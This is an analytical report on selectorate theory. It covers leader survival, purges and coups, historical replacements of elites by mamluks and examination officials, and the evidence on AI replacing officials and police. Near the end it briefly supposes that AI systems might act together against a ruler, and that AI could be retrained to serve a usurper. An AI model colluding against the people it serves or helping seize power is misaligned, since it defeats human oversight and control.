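If supporters feel safer the longer a leader keeps them, he should be able to pay them less in his tenth year than in his first. Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They took their main measures from V-Dem, which asks experts to rate each country's institutions. They used public-sector corruption as a proxy for private goods and equal access to public services as a proxy for public goods. They also included freedom of assembly, which costs a government little money but helps its opponents organise. They scored each of the three from 0 to 1 and added the scores to measure total rewards. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for coalition size, income, growth, population and natural resources.

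The table gives their estimates as percentages of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary across the sample. The smaller coalition is at the 25th percentile of the sample and the larger one at the 70th.

| Measure | From a leader's first year to his tenth | From a smaller coalition to a larger one |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | down 13% | up about 100% |
| Equal access to public services | down about 10% | up about 40% |
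| Private goods as a share of private and public goods | up about 10% | down about 25% |
| Freedom of assembly | down about 20% | up 120% |

All the changes over time are in the predicted direction, but they are much smaller than the differences between coalitions. The fall in total rewards does not show that insiders received less. The total is a simple sum of three scores, and the published estimates imply that one of them, corruption, rose by about 0.02 on its scale between the first and tenth years while the other two fell. The public lost services and freedoms, but there is no sign that the generals and ministers of a small coalition, who live mainly on private goods, became cheaper, though corruption across a whole public sector is only a rough guide to what a general receives. The rise in corruption does not contradict the theory of Melnick and colleagues, which makes no prediction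 about the absolute amount of private goods.

Most of the results lost statistical significance when Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with himself. This test is very demanding because the average leader served about four years, but long-serving leaders may still differ from the others from the start. Two findings remained statistically significant, that leaders allowed less freedom of assembly and used more torture the longer they stayed in office.

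None of these measures shows whether supporters felt safe. A new leader might also start with more supporters than he needs and spend less as he drops them, even if those who remain feel no safer. Melnick and colleagues account for coalition size, but they infer it from a country's institutions, so their index would not detect the departure of a few dozen surplus allies.

### When supporters expect the leader to die

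A leader's illness is a better test, because it threatens his supporters' income and nobody chooses when it begins. If h is the chance that he lives to the next round, a supporter's chance of keeping his place is γ_I = h + (1 − h)γ_C. The leader's advantage is then h times what it would be if he were certain to live, so an even chance of dying halves it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied 1,473 leaders. They searched obituaries for the causes of death of the 1,048 leaders in their records who had died within ten years of leaving office. They attributed 446 of these deaths to chronic diseases such as cancer, which people close to a leader would probably notice. They then tested whether leaders who would soon die of natural causes were more likely to lose office before they died, not counting deaths in office as losses of office.

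In the year he died of a chronic disease, a leader was nearly four times as likely to be overthrown or voted out as a healthy leader. The estimate implies that he was about twice as likely the year before. This is the best evidence that supporters look ahead, but it has three weaknesses.

Leaders close to death from other natural causes, which their supporters were less likely to foresee, also faced about two and a half times the usual risk. This figure and the one for chronic disease differ by well under the margin of error. Losing office may have hastened some of these deaths, in which case the causation runs the other way.

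The theory also implies that illness should endanger leaders most in small coalitions, where a supporter has the most private income to lose. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report this pattern in their abstract, but they found no significant difference when they tested whether the effect of illness varied with coalition size. The estimate is so imprecise that illness could be several times more dangerous to leaders of small coalitions than to leaders of large ones, or several times less dangerous.

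Finally, a leader can lose office while the generals remain loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked separately at coups, revolts and other irregular removals. Chronic illness had about as large an effect on these as on removals under the normal rules, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. They had only 186 irregular removals, and they point out that many overthrown leaders are killed, which hides any illness they had and makes the effect harder to detect.

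In a later study of coups, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) used about 7,400 country-years from 162 countries and counted both failed and successful coups. Their estimates imply that a leader's chronic illness raises the annual chance of a coup by about six percentage points when the coalition is mid-sized. In the smallest coalitions, the estimated effect is a decrease of about nine points, but it is not significant at the 5% level.

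The theory does not obviously explain why generals in the smallest coalitions would be calmer about a dying leader. One explanation is that regimes where power passes within a family, an army or a party score low on the 2022 index. A prince or party secretary in such a regime may already know the heir and expect to keep his place. If so, these regimes are a poor guide to how officers would behave if they did not know who would keep their places under the next leader.

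In 2018, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested another possible explanation, that sick leaders fall simply because they govern badly. If so, economic growth should decline as a leader's health fails, but it was about 2.2 percentage points higher in the year a leader died of chronic disease. This fits their prediction that sick leaders would spend more to keep their supporters. But growth does not measure what supporters receive, and it can rise for many other reasons.

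### Whether time makes a leader safer

On average, leaders with the smallest coalitions in the 2018 data stayed in office for 5.2 years, compared with 3.1 years for those with the largest. The small-coalition leaders were more likely to lose office in their first year, but also more likely to still be in office after ten years. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that a small-coalition leader's annual risk of being removed by domestic opponents falls by about two-thirds between his first and tenth years, while a large-coalition leader's risk hardly changes.

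Coups and revolts did not follow this pattern, even though it looks like the effect of growing loyalty. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith separated the ways of losing office and found that small-coalition leaders became much less likely over time to lose it under the normal rules, while their risk of irregular removal remained roughly constant. In the smallest coalitions, irregular removals accounted for 46% of all departures. The 2022 study also found no significant relationship between a leader's time in office and the chance of a coup.

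Melnick and colleagues write that there is robust evidence for the predicted decline in depositions and revolutions, citing Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Anticipating Instability* (2025). Depositions overall could well decline while officers remain about as likely to attempt a coup in a leader's tenth year as in his second. The decline could also partly reflect which leaders survive. If some are fragile from the start, they fall early, and the rest are overthrown less often even if no individual leader has become safer.

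The data fit the life cycle theory best for orderly removals, which are not what a ruler with an army of machines would mainly fear. This is a further reason to doubt that officers who keep their posts after automation will become steadily more loyal.

### When the selectorate is large

The claim that replaceability produces loyalty depends most directly on the size of the selectorate. In their 2018 study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith included selectorate size, coded as small, medium or large, alongside coalition size. The estimates in the table compare the largest selectorates with the smallest.

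| How the leader loses office | Risk with the largest selectorate, compared with the smallest |
|---|---|
| Any removal by domestic opponents | about half |
| Removal under the normal rules | about 60% higher |
| Coup, revolt or other irregular removal | about 80% lower |

The last figure is the strongest statistical support for the view that replaceable supporters are loyal. It hardly changes when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith leave out the countries with the largest coalitions, which almost never have coups.

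The measure of selectorate size depends partly on whether a country has a legislature. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use this to explain why orderly removals are more common where the selectorate is large, but it also provides another explanation for the scarcity of coups. A legislature, like Myerson's court, lets supporters meet and complain together. They may be loyal because this makes them less afraid of their own leader, more than because many people could replace them under a rival. Both explanations fit the same figure, but they have opposite implications for a president who plans to make his officers disposable.

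The comparison is also between extremes, such as a junta and a state where every adult belongs to the selectorate. A three-value scale cannot show whether supporters become more loyal when the risk of exclusion rises from 90% to 99%, as it did in the earlier AI example.

The 2018 study also does not test whether supporters in a large selectorate accept lower pay. A leader might survive longer with a large selectorate and still pay his generals just as much. Melnick and colleagues do measure rewards, but they examine coalition size and time in office and do not include the selectorate, so their data cannot show whether replaceable supporters are cheap.

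### Purges and coups

The obvious test is what survivors do in the years after a purge. If fear of dismissal weakens their loyalty, coups should become more likely, but if fear of exclusion is stronger, they should go on obeying, like the officials who cheered Saddam Hussein.

Most of the available evidence concerns the reverse relationship, in which the danger of a coup leads to a purge. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) models how leaders respond to threats before anyone acts on them, and the 2022 study tests the model's predictions. It first estimates each leader's risk of a coup from his health, age and time in office, the level of protest, the economy and the country's institutions. It then relates that risk to changes in the coalition over three years. When the estimated risk of a coup was ten percentage points higher, the coalition index fell by about 0.04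 on a scale from 0 to 1. When revolution was the greater danger, coalitions tended to grow.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret a shrinking coalition as a purge, but they do not observe dismissals. Their index combines the independence of the electoral authority, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party and whether succession is closed to outsiders. None of these would change if a president purged half of his generals and promoted their deputies, or replaced the generals with software. If he banned an opposition party, he would appear to have purged his coalition even if every minister kept his post. The contraction also occurs mainly in mid-sized coalitions, and the estimates show none in the very smallest.

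One result in the 2022 study bears more directly on whether a shake-up protects a leader. Institutions changed a great deal when leaders faced a high estimated risk and survived. When leaders fell, the estimated risk made little difference to how much institutions changed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that the leaders who fell had failed to act. But new rulers often change institutions for their own reasons, which could hide what their predecessors did. The institutional changes also include concessions as well as purges, so the result does not show that dismissing supporters keeps a leader safe.

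Coups are also hard to use as a test of either view, because leaders may see danger coming and prevent it. The regimes with the most frightened officers may then have no more coups than the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect coups to be hard to predict for this reason. Their model accounts for less than 4% of the variation in coups within countries, though poor measurement would produce the same low figure. An absence of coups after a purge could therefore mean that the survivors were loyal, too closely watched to act, or bought off.

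### Loyalty in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by setting the rules themselves. *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2015) reports an experiment in which each leader played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within his own group and then stood for re-selection. Bausch varied the size of the coalition each leader needed. People who had supported a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than people who had not, but supporters of large-coalition leaders gained no such advantage.

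Small-coalition leaders therefore tended to reward loyalty, which gave supporters a reason to value a place with the leader they already had. These leaders' earnings also rose over time, and Bausch infers that they narrowed their coalitions once they had consolidated power. If he is right, some supporters lost their places while the leader grew richer, as a president with AI might hope. An earlier experiment, *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2014), found that leaders earned more under autocratic rules than under democratic ones and invested less in public goods. Both results fit the claim that small coalitions are profitable for leaders, but they do not show whether the profit comes from supporters' fear of exclusion or just from having fewer people to satisfy.

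*Ruling the Roost* (2024) suggests that people may follow their interests less closely than the theory assumes. In its experiment, groups of six players competed for chickens, which made their owners more powerful. When players could use patronage, winning a chicken made further wins more likely. On average, the top player won almost half of the chickens and the bottom player won 2%. Without patronage, the shares were 20% and 13%. Patronage clearly helped the powerful stay powerful, but the effect was weaker than the theory predicted. The experiment was about the rewards a leader can offer, and did not vary a supporter's chance of being excluded or dismissed.

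*Participant Instructions*, a handout, describes a game better suited to testing exclusion. A leader has 100 points, which he can keep, share among "eligible" members of the selectorate, or partly spend on a public good that costs 40 points and gives everyone 5. The eligible members then vote on whether to keep him. If they keep him, everyone stays in the same role. If they remove him, everyone receives 1 point for that round, and a random draw from the selectorate decides who leads next and who is eligible. The leader cannot drop an individual supporter, so the dismissal risk is zero, and the experimenter sets the exclusion risk by choosing how many members of the selectorate are eligible.

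The game leaves out the rival's opening offer, which in the 2002 model prevents loyalty from becoming very cheap. Anyone who votes the leader out also has a chance of becoming leader, and a larger selectorate reduces both that chance and his chance of being eligible. The game would test both fears if it added a rule that every eligible member faces a known chance of losing his place after each successful vote. An experimenter could then raise the exclusion risk and the dismissal risk separately and see how much the leader had to pay.

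### Telling the two fears apart

The existing data cannot distinguish fear of exclusion by a rival from fear of dismissal by a healthy leader. A leader's illness separates a supporter's doubts about his present place from his prospects under a rival, and the health results suggest that such doubts matter. But a dying leader threatens everyone's place at once and has little time left to punish a plotter. A president who is replacing his officers with AI can reassure some of them, dismiss others and expect to be in office next year. His officers may be just as worried as a dying leader's supporters but much less willing to act against their leader.

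AI would also change both risks together. Suppose it raised the exclusion risk from 90% to 99% and the dismissal risk from zero to 9%. The gap would still be 90 percentage points, so supporters' loyalty would stay the same unless the value of a place changed. If the dismissal risk rose by more than nine points, loyalty would weaken. In a regime like this one, the dismissal risk has more room to rise than the exclusion risk, which is already close to its limit.

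A convincing historical test would need records of which people lost their posts, which colleagues had reason to expect the same treatment, and what those colleagues did next. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assembled some of this material for *Anticipating Instability*, including separate data on cabinet turnover and military purges. If plots increased among the survivors of a purge in regimes where the selectorate and the coalition had stayed the same size, that would be evidence of the fear that an AI stand-in is most likely to create.

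## What happened when rulers replaced their elites before

Records of individual purges are scarce, but there is a good deal of evidence about two much larger replacements. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers filled their armies with imported slaves and relied less on local landowners. From the seventh century, Chinese emperors opened government posts to men who passed an examination, and birth came to matter less over the following centuries. Both groups owed their positions to the ruler and had little standing of their own. AI stand-ins appeal to rulers partly for the same reason. The slave soldiers did not make their masters secure, and although the examination officials may have, the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears.

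### Slave soldiers

A mamluk (Arabic for "owned") was a soldier whom a ruler or commander had bought as a boy, often from the Turkic peoples of the steppe. His master converted him to Islam, trained him for years and usually freed him when he was ready to serve. He looks like an ideal supporter in selectorate theory because he had no family nearby, no estate and no tribe to call on, and his master could always buy another boy.

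*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares the reigns of Christian kings in Western Europe with those of Muslim sultans. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but later the kings lasted longer. *Feudalism as a contested concept*, an essay on how scholars received the article, dates the divergence to the tenth century. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned website that compares several datasets, charts smoothed figures from Blaydes and Chaney's data for 1000 to 1800. Average reigns stay between about 15 and 18 years in Europe but fall from about 16 years to about 11 in the Islamic world. In these figures, most of the gap opens after 1000.

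Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap to how rulers raised troops. Early medieval kings collected too little tax to pay an army, so they required landowners to supply soldiers. The landowners then had armed men and an income that the king did not control, so they could force him to bargain. Blaydes and Chaney associate the resulting limits on kings with longer reigns. A sultan who had mamluks did not need local notables to lead his army, so the notables never gained the same leverage over him. The argument resembles Myerson's, in which a leader is stronger when his supporters can punish him for breaking his promises.

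This is evidence against the idea that a ruler becomes safer when his supporters have no standing of their own. But Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap partly to European kings becoming less likely to lose their thrones. So mamluks may only have kept sultans from becoming as safe as European kings, without making them less safe than earlier Muslim rulers. The two regions also differed in ways unrelated to their armies. For example, European crowns increasingly passed to a single heir under fixed rules, while a sultan's sons and brothers often fought over the succession.

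Historians have mostly ignored the article. According to *Feudalism as a contested concept*, almost all of its 319 citations came from social scientists. Many medievalists reject the word "feudalism". Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that it had too many definitions, and Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers largely created the standard picture, in which lords granted land to vassals in return for military service. The essay argues that the word is still useful to social scientists.

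Two other objections in the essay concern dates and matter more to the argument about armies. The first is that Blaydes and Chaney give Charlemagne, who died in 814, a pivotal role, though rulers had relied on levies long before him. The second concerns their argument that kings needed wealthy men who could afford to fight on horseback in armour. The essay dates this style of combat to the late eleventh or early twelfth century, at least a century after it places the divergence in reigns. If these dates are right, expensive cavalry cannot explain how the gap began, though it might help explain why the gap lasted.

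The mamluks' rise to power in Egypt shows more directly how such soldiers could turn on a ruler. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Turkish slaves in the 1240s and made them the core of his army. He died in 1249, while French crusaders were invading Egypt. His mamluks helped defeat the French, and his son Turanshah arrived to take the throne. Turanshah began giving high posts to followers he had brought with him, and his father's mamluks feared for their positions and lives. They killed him in May 1250. One of their commanders soon became sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

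Al-Salih's soldiers had been loyal to the man who bought them, but not to his heir, Turanshah. Their risk of dismissal rose sharply when the throne changed hands, and they had little fear of being excluded under the next ruler because they expected to choose him themselves. The large pool of possible replacements didn't help Turanshah either, because each new boy the traders brought would need years of training. On the day of the mutiny, he had only the soldiers already there.

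Something similar had happened in Iraq four centuries earlier. The caliph al-Mu'tasim built up a corps of Turkish slave soldiers in the 830s and moved his capital to house them. Between 861 and 870, Turkish officers killed or deposed four of his successors.

The Egyptian case also complicates the statistics. After 1250 the mamluks no longer served a separate dynasty, and any senior commander could hope to become sultan himself. More than forty sultans held the throne in 267 years. Their short reigns are better evidence of how armed men treated a ruler from their own ranks than of how safe it was for an established ruler to employ such men.

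### Examination officials

Chinese emperors had long tested men whom officials nominated for government service before an edict of 622 opened the civil service examination to most men. In its mature form, the system consisted of three written examinations, held every three years, first in the provinces and then in the capital. The best 100 to 300 candidates received a degree and a post. From the Song dynasty (960–1279) onward, clerks copied the papers so that examiners could not recognise anyone's handwriting.

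The examination greatly enlarged the pool from which an emperor could choose. About half of the candidates passed the first-stage prefectural examinations in 1009, but only about one in 200 did in 1275. These pass rates give some idea of how many men were ready to take an official's place. If we used them as W/S, the simple formula with a δ of 0.9 would put the cost of loyalty at 18.2% of revenue in 1009 and 10.0% in 1275. This is only an illustration, since passing at that level did not bring anyone into the emperor's winning coalition.

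Huang and Yang (2022), in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, argue that the examination helped emperors stay in power. They analysed 12,752 candidates from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), using the number of wives as a measure of a family's wealth and the father's position as a measure of its political connections. Family background made no significant difference to results at the first two levels. At the highest level, which determined who got the most powerful posts, candidates from wealthier families did worse. Huang and Yang suggest that the court may have discriminated against them to keep out men whose land or money gave them power independent of the throne. The poorer candidates who reached that level may also have been more able, which could produce the same result without discrimination.

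These results concern whom emperors promoted, and do not show whether the officials were loyal or helped emperors last longer. For the link with long reigns, Huang and Yang draw on a companion study, *The Great Political Divergence*. In a preliminary draft, Yang and Huang (2021) assembled data on 4,119 rulers from 112 historical states. After they controlled for country and century, rulers who held examinations reigned significantly longer than those who did not. The same was true of rulers who called parliaments. In Korea, rulers had been growing less secure for centuries, but became much safer as the examinations expanded in the fifteenth century. A new dynasty had also taken power in 1392, which may account for some of the change.

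Yang and Huang count a ruler as having used the examination if he held at least one during his reign, which creates a serious problem because rulers who last longer have more opportunities to hold one. If examinations took place every three years, a one-year reign would have only about a one-in-three chance of including one. Long reigns would therefore be associated with examinations even if examinations had no effect on a ruler's security. The estimate for parliaments has the same flaw.

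Comparing dynasties does not settle the question either. In a 2023 book, Huang reported that reigns averaged 16 years up to the Sui dynasty, which introduced the examination, and 25 years after it. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* objects that the comparison rests on 13 observations, one of which combines 361 years of political division and roughly 90 rulers.

The same website gives figures for each dynasty, based on data that Yuhua Wang, a political scientist at Harvard, collected on 249 rulers. The table combines these figures into four longer periods. The averages were calculated for this report and leave out the short Qin dynasty.

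| Period | How officials were chosen | Average reign | Share of rulers deposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, 202 BC–AD 220 | Nomination, often with a test | 16.5 years | 12% |
| Division and Sui, 220–618 | Largely family rank, with some tests | 10.5 years | 39% |
| Tang and Five Dynasties, 618–960 | Open examination, alongside other routes | 11.8 years | 30% |
| Song to Qing, 960–1911 | Examination, increasingly the main route | 19.3 years | 10% |

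Emperors were much safer after 960 than under the Tang, but Han emperors had been nearly as safe without an open examination. Political unity may explain much of this pattern, since emperors were least safe in the centuries when China was mostly divided. The Tang fit Huang and Yang's argument poorly, because they held open examinations for most of their rule, yet elites deposed seven of their 23 rulers in the data. One possible reply is that the examination did not become dominant until later.

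(The website's own chart puts the risk of deposition around the year 1000 at 55%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Its table also includes more rulers for the Song period than there were Song emperors, so it probably counts rulers of neighbouring states.)

According to the website, Zhiwu Chen and Zhan Lin (2026) found that the length of Chinese reigns did not increase lastingly and that killings of rulers declined at a similar pace in China and Europe after about 700. Since most of Europe had no comparable examination, something else must explain at least part of the decline.

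There are several possible explanations for the end of the Tang aristocracy. VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, a summary of a book by Wang, emphasises a rebellion in the late ninth century that physically destroyed it. Song emperors expanded the civil service examination to restructure the elite after their most dangerous rivals had gone. If so, the examination may have helped prevent a new aristocracy from forming, but it did not remove the old one.

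In *A Theory of Power Structure and Institutional Compatibility*, Roland, Jia and Xie see the examination as one expression of a wider balance of power. China's rulers had more absolute power than Europe's, and the gap between commoners and elites was smaller in China. An emperor strong enough to fill his government with commoners might have been hard to overthrow anyway.

In *Sons and Lovers*, Wang (2018) studies marriage and inheritance norms using data on more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800. These norms could matter because supporters who know and trust the heir have less reason to desert an ageing ruler.

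Control of the army could matter as much as any of these. The first Song emperor was a general who took the throne in 960 with his troops' help. According to a famous story, he later invited his senior commanders to drink with him and persuaded them to give up their commands in exchange for estates and comfortable retirements. Whether or not the banquet took place, he and his successors kept tight control over their generals, which may have protected them from coups more than the examination did.

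Safer emperors did not necessarily rule a richer state, either. The website reports that government revenue fell from about 17% of the economy under the Song to about 1% in the late Qing. Wang argues that rulers accepted a weaker state in exchange for safety. The decline does not fit easily with the idea that replaceable supporters make a leader rich, although government revenue is not the same as the rents an emperor kept for himself.

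In *Noble No More*, Chen, Fan and Huang (2023) found that elites of the examination era faced a higher risk of political purges outside the law and died younger. They followed the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644 and used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how outcomes changed for groups that a reform affected differently. They argue that the nobility had restrained emperors, and that nobody in the elite was safe once the examination had weakened the nobility.

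This is the closest historical parallel to a rise in both risks at once. A rival who took power could replace officials more easily because there were many candidates, and the emperor they already served could remove them more easily because they had lost the nobility's protection. If the examination did make emperors safer, officials' fear of their own ruler did not cancel the benefit. The reason could be that they feared exclusion more, or that they had no army with which to act on their fear.

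### Armed and unarmed substitutes

The two groups differed in several ways that bear on whether a ruler could rely on them.

| | Mamluks | Examination officials |
|---|---|---|
| Did they hold force? | Yes, they formed the core of the army | Usually not, and few had troops of their own |
| Could they act together? | Easily, because they lived and trained together | With more difficulty, though they formed factions at court |
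| How large was the pool behind them? | Many boys for sale, but few trained soldiers at any moment | Very large, with many candidates already prepared |
| Could a rival take them over? | Yes, during a coup, and they could also choose a ruler themselves | Yes, but usually after he had won |

New rulers regularly kept on officials who had been chosen by examination. The Mongols restored the examination in 1315, a few decades after conquering China, and the Manchus resumed it soon after they took Beijing in 1644. Officials who would work for any winner were of limited use to a ruler in danger, but they were also less of a threat to him, because a rival could not use them to seize the palace.

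The mamluks and the officials differed in force, cohesion and the number of trained replacements, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The palace eunuchs of Tang China offer a better test of the effect of force. They too depended on the emperor and could not found families of their own, yet they began to choose emperors once they commanded the palace army. The examination continued throughout, but its large pool of unarmed candidates did not protect emperors from the eunuchs. This suggests that force was decisive, although the eunuchs' daily access to the emperor also helped them.

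In selectorate theory's terms, a sultan who replaced landowners with mamluks still had a small coalition, now made up of soldiers who were hard to replace at short notice. An emperor who replaced noble administrators with examination graduates might have shrunk his coalition, if the nobles could threaten him and the graduates could not. The change in who held power over the ruler would matter more than the size of the pool of candidates.

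### How far the comparison extends to AI

An army of robots resembles a regiment of mamluks in that whoever controls it during a crisis may be able to decide who rules, whereas a system that drafts documents is more like an examination official. Egypt's mamluk sultans also depended on foreign merchants for new recruits, and they negotiated with the Byzantine emperor to let slave ships through the Bosporus. A ruler who bought his AI systems abroad would depend on foreigners in the same way.

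The Chinese case also suggests that an elite may not resist its replacement if the change is slow enough. The main histories of the Tang record no opposition to the edict of 622, even though it opened the way for commoners to compete with aristocrats. Few people passed the examination at first, and aristocratic families had the books and leisure to prepare their sons. In Japan, however, Yang and Huang note that powerful families blocked the examination. Officers who watch AI take over advisory work might also see little threat in it at first, but they would probably recognize the threat sooner than the Tang aristocrats did.

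The analogy to AI has a basic flaw, because sultans and emperors replaced people with other people, who also expected pay. The historical cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when a leader can draw on a larger pool of candidates than of what happens when he needs fewer people.

Mamluks had ambitions of their own and could talk to one another, and both helped them overthrow their masters. But rulers could also use their subordinates' interests to keep them loyal. A mamluk could hope for a command and an examination official for a higher post, and a Chinese family that had spent years preparing a son for the examination had a reason to want the dynasty to survive. Veitch's argument implies that a ruler could not secure a machine's loyalty this way. Whether AI systems might act together against him for other reasons depends on their design and training, and the history of slave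 regiments is little guide to that.

A change of ruler would also work differently with AI. Al-Salih's soldiers had spent their youth in his service, and his son Turanshah could not order them to transfer that loyalty to him. Developers could retrain an AI system to obey a new ruler, which could spare an heir Turanshah's fate but would help a usurper just as much.

The examination may also have protected emperors in a way that AI would not. In Yang and Huang's model, instability arises when official rank does not match real power, for example when a commoner with great military talent has no place in the government. Examinations identify able people so that the state can give them posts. A ruler who automated those posts would leave more able and ambitious people outside the government, where they might have the skill and motive to organise against him.

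The people who run the AI are the closest modern counterpart to the mamluks, because they too may know one another well and take years to replace. But they have no weapons of their own, so they could threaten a ruler only through the machines.

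## How far AI can now do the work of officers, administrators and enforcers

The prospect of being replaced by AI can frighten a colonel only if he thinks AI could do his job and a leader would dare to use it. By late 2026, governments had good evidence that AI could do parts of many officials' jobs. There was some evidence that police forces with AI hire fewer patrol officers, but much less evidence that AI could take over a command.

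AI can take over many of a person's tasks, but the leader may still need somebody in the post. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as summarising a report or finding a face in a crowd. Someone who holds a post also has to notice what needs doing, choose between conflicting instructions, give orders that other people will follow, and answer for mistakes.

Researchers often rate AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A common standard is success half of the time. That is good enough for a tool whose user can check the answer and try again, but far too low for the holder of a post. Suppose an AI stand-in handled each day's work correctly 99% of the time, with unrelated errors on different days. It would have an 8% chance of getting through a year of 250 working days without a failure. At 99.9% a day, the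 chance would be 78%. Test tasks also tend to have clear instructions and checkable results, whereas a minister's private secretary spends much of the day working out what the minister would want.

### Administrators

France tested an AI assistant for ten months before offering it to all public sector workers. According to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), the assistant cut the time spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%. An official who spent half his week writing and a quarter summarising would save about a tenth of his time. Ten such officials would together save one official's hours, but the assistant could not do any of their jobs. The French government says it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants.

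Some reported gains are larger. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that Virginia cut permit processing time by nearly 80% using AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Like the French figures, this measures speed and not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether permit offices now make more mistakes or fewer.

In October 2026 the Dutch government announced the boldest plan for turning such savings into job cuts. It would cut about 25,000 civil service jobs, roughly 15% of the total, to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Police and defence are exempt. Some other departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). The cabinet chose the number of jobs to cut before presenting its plans for using AI, which are due in early 2027. The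 civil service had grown by 41% since 2018, so even after the cuts it would be about 19% larger than it was then. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, pointed out that the government had hired more people after earlier cuts.

New Zealand plans to cut 8,700 public sector jobs, use more AI and save NZ$2.4 billion over four years. RNZ's *Replacing public servants with AI could come with hidden costs, critics warn* (2026) reports that the minister responsible did not have an exact figure when the opposition asked in parliament what the AI would cost. Alexandra Andhov, a law professor at the University of Auckland, warned that the state would have to keep paying for licences, upgrades and oversight, and that AI companies currently subsidise their prices to win customers.

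In the United States, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced in April that it would automate a million hours of work a year, equivalent to only about 550 full-time jobs. Savage Minds' commentary *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the agency had by then cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. As in the Netherlands, the decision to employ fewer people came before the automation that was supposed to help the remaining staff cope. An official can therefore lose his job because a minister believes in AI, whether or not AI can do the work.

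The United Arab Emirates is closer to the regimes for which selectorate theory is most relevant, because its rulers do not depend on winning elections. In April 2026 its cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) reports that Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother and chairman of the Presidential Court, would oversee the change. He has also ordered the Court to convert 75% of its own services. The plan thus does not threaten the places of the people closest to the president, who are directing the automation.

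The UAE has so far encouraged its other officials to help with automation. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes the minister of cabinet affairs as saying that such AI "does not replace people". His ministry and the Presidential Court have each created an award for employees who build the best AI agents. Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, lists the targets of the strategy that the cabinet approved in November, which include training 80,000 federal employees and halving the time government operations take. She lists no target for job cuts. This approach makes sense for a ruler who needs his officials' help to automate their work, since people who expect to be dismissed have a reason to make the new system fail.

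It is too early to judge the results. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the 50% target was achievable if it included services in which AI only assists people. He thought a lack of trust and unclear accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A country could therefore meet such a target while people still made every politically important decision.

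AI also creates work for administrators. Chris Schmitz and colleagues have documented 84 cases in 11 countries of what they call "agentic flooding", in which people use AI to send governments far more complaints, court claims and requests. British benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefit claimants appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. Other things also changed, so AI may explain only part of the rise. An autocrat could ignore the extra complaints more easily than a British minister can, but he would then lose one of his few ways of learning what his officials are doing.

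AI now replaces some of the tasks of most administrators, so a smaller staff can do the same work. Junior officials have become somewhat easier to do without, but some officials have become more valuable because governments need people who understand both the department and the software. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reports that Anthropic engineers will work with British civil servants on an assistant for the government's website and teach them enough for the government to maintain it. Those civil servants will be much harder to replace because they will be operators as well as administrators.

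Few administrators can unseat a leader, so even cuts on the Dutch scale would barely change the size of a winning coalition. A minister whose department is half automated still belongs to the coalition, though he may have fewer subordinates to turn against the leader.

### Enforcers

The best evidence on whether AI reduces the number of enforcers comes from China in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched local unrest with police departments' purchase records. Where unrest was one standard deviation higher, the police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. A year after a department bought this software, it was hiring significantly fewer police, and a larger share of its recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols.

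Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition software reduced unrest in China. Simply comparing places with more and less of the software would have been misleading, because places prone to unrest buy more of it. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. The researchers tested whether weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

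| What the local government had more of (by one standard deviation) | Effect of unrest-prone weather |
|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI for the police | About a quarter smaller |
| Facial-recognition AI together with high-resolution cameras | About half as large |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| AI for agencies other than the police | No significant reduction |

The last row makes it less likely that the places with police AI were calmer just because they had more modern governments. They may still differ in other ways, since purchases of police AI, unlike the weather, are not random. The estimate in the first row is fairly imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the analysis, but reaches the usual 5% level when Beraja and colleagues control for population. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly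 on AI.

These results concern recruitment, so they do not show that anyone already in the Chinese police lost their job. The officers who interpreted the software's output also became more important. A regime that hires fewer officers to patrol and more to work at screens needs a smaller police force, but it may depend more on the officers who see what the software reports.

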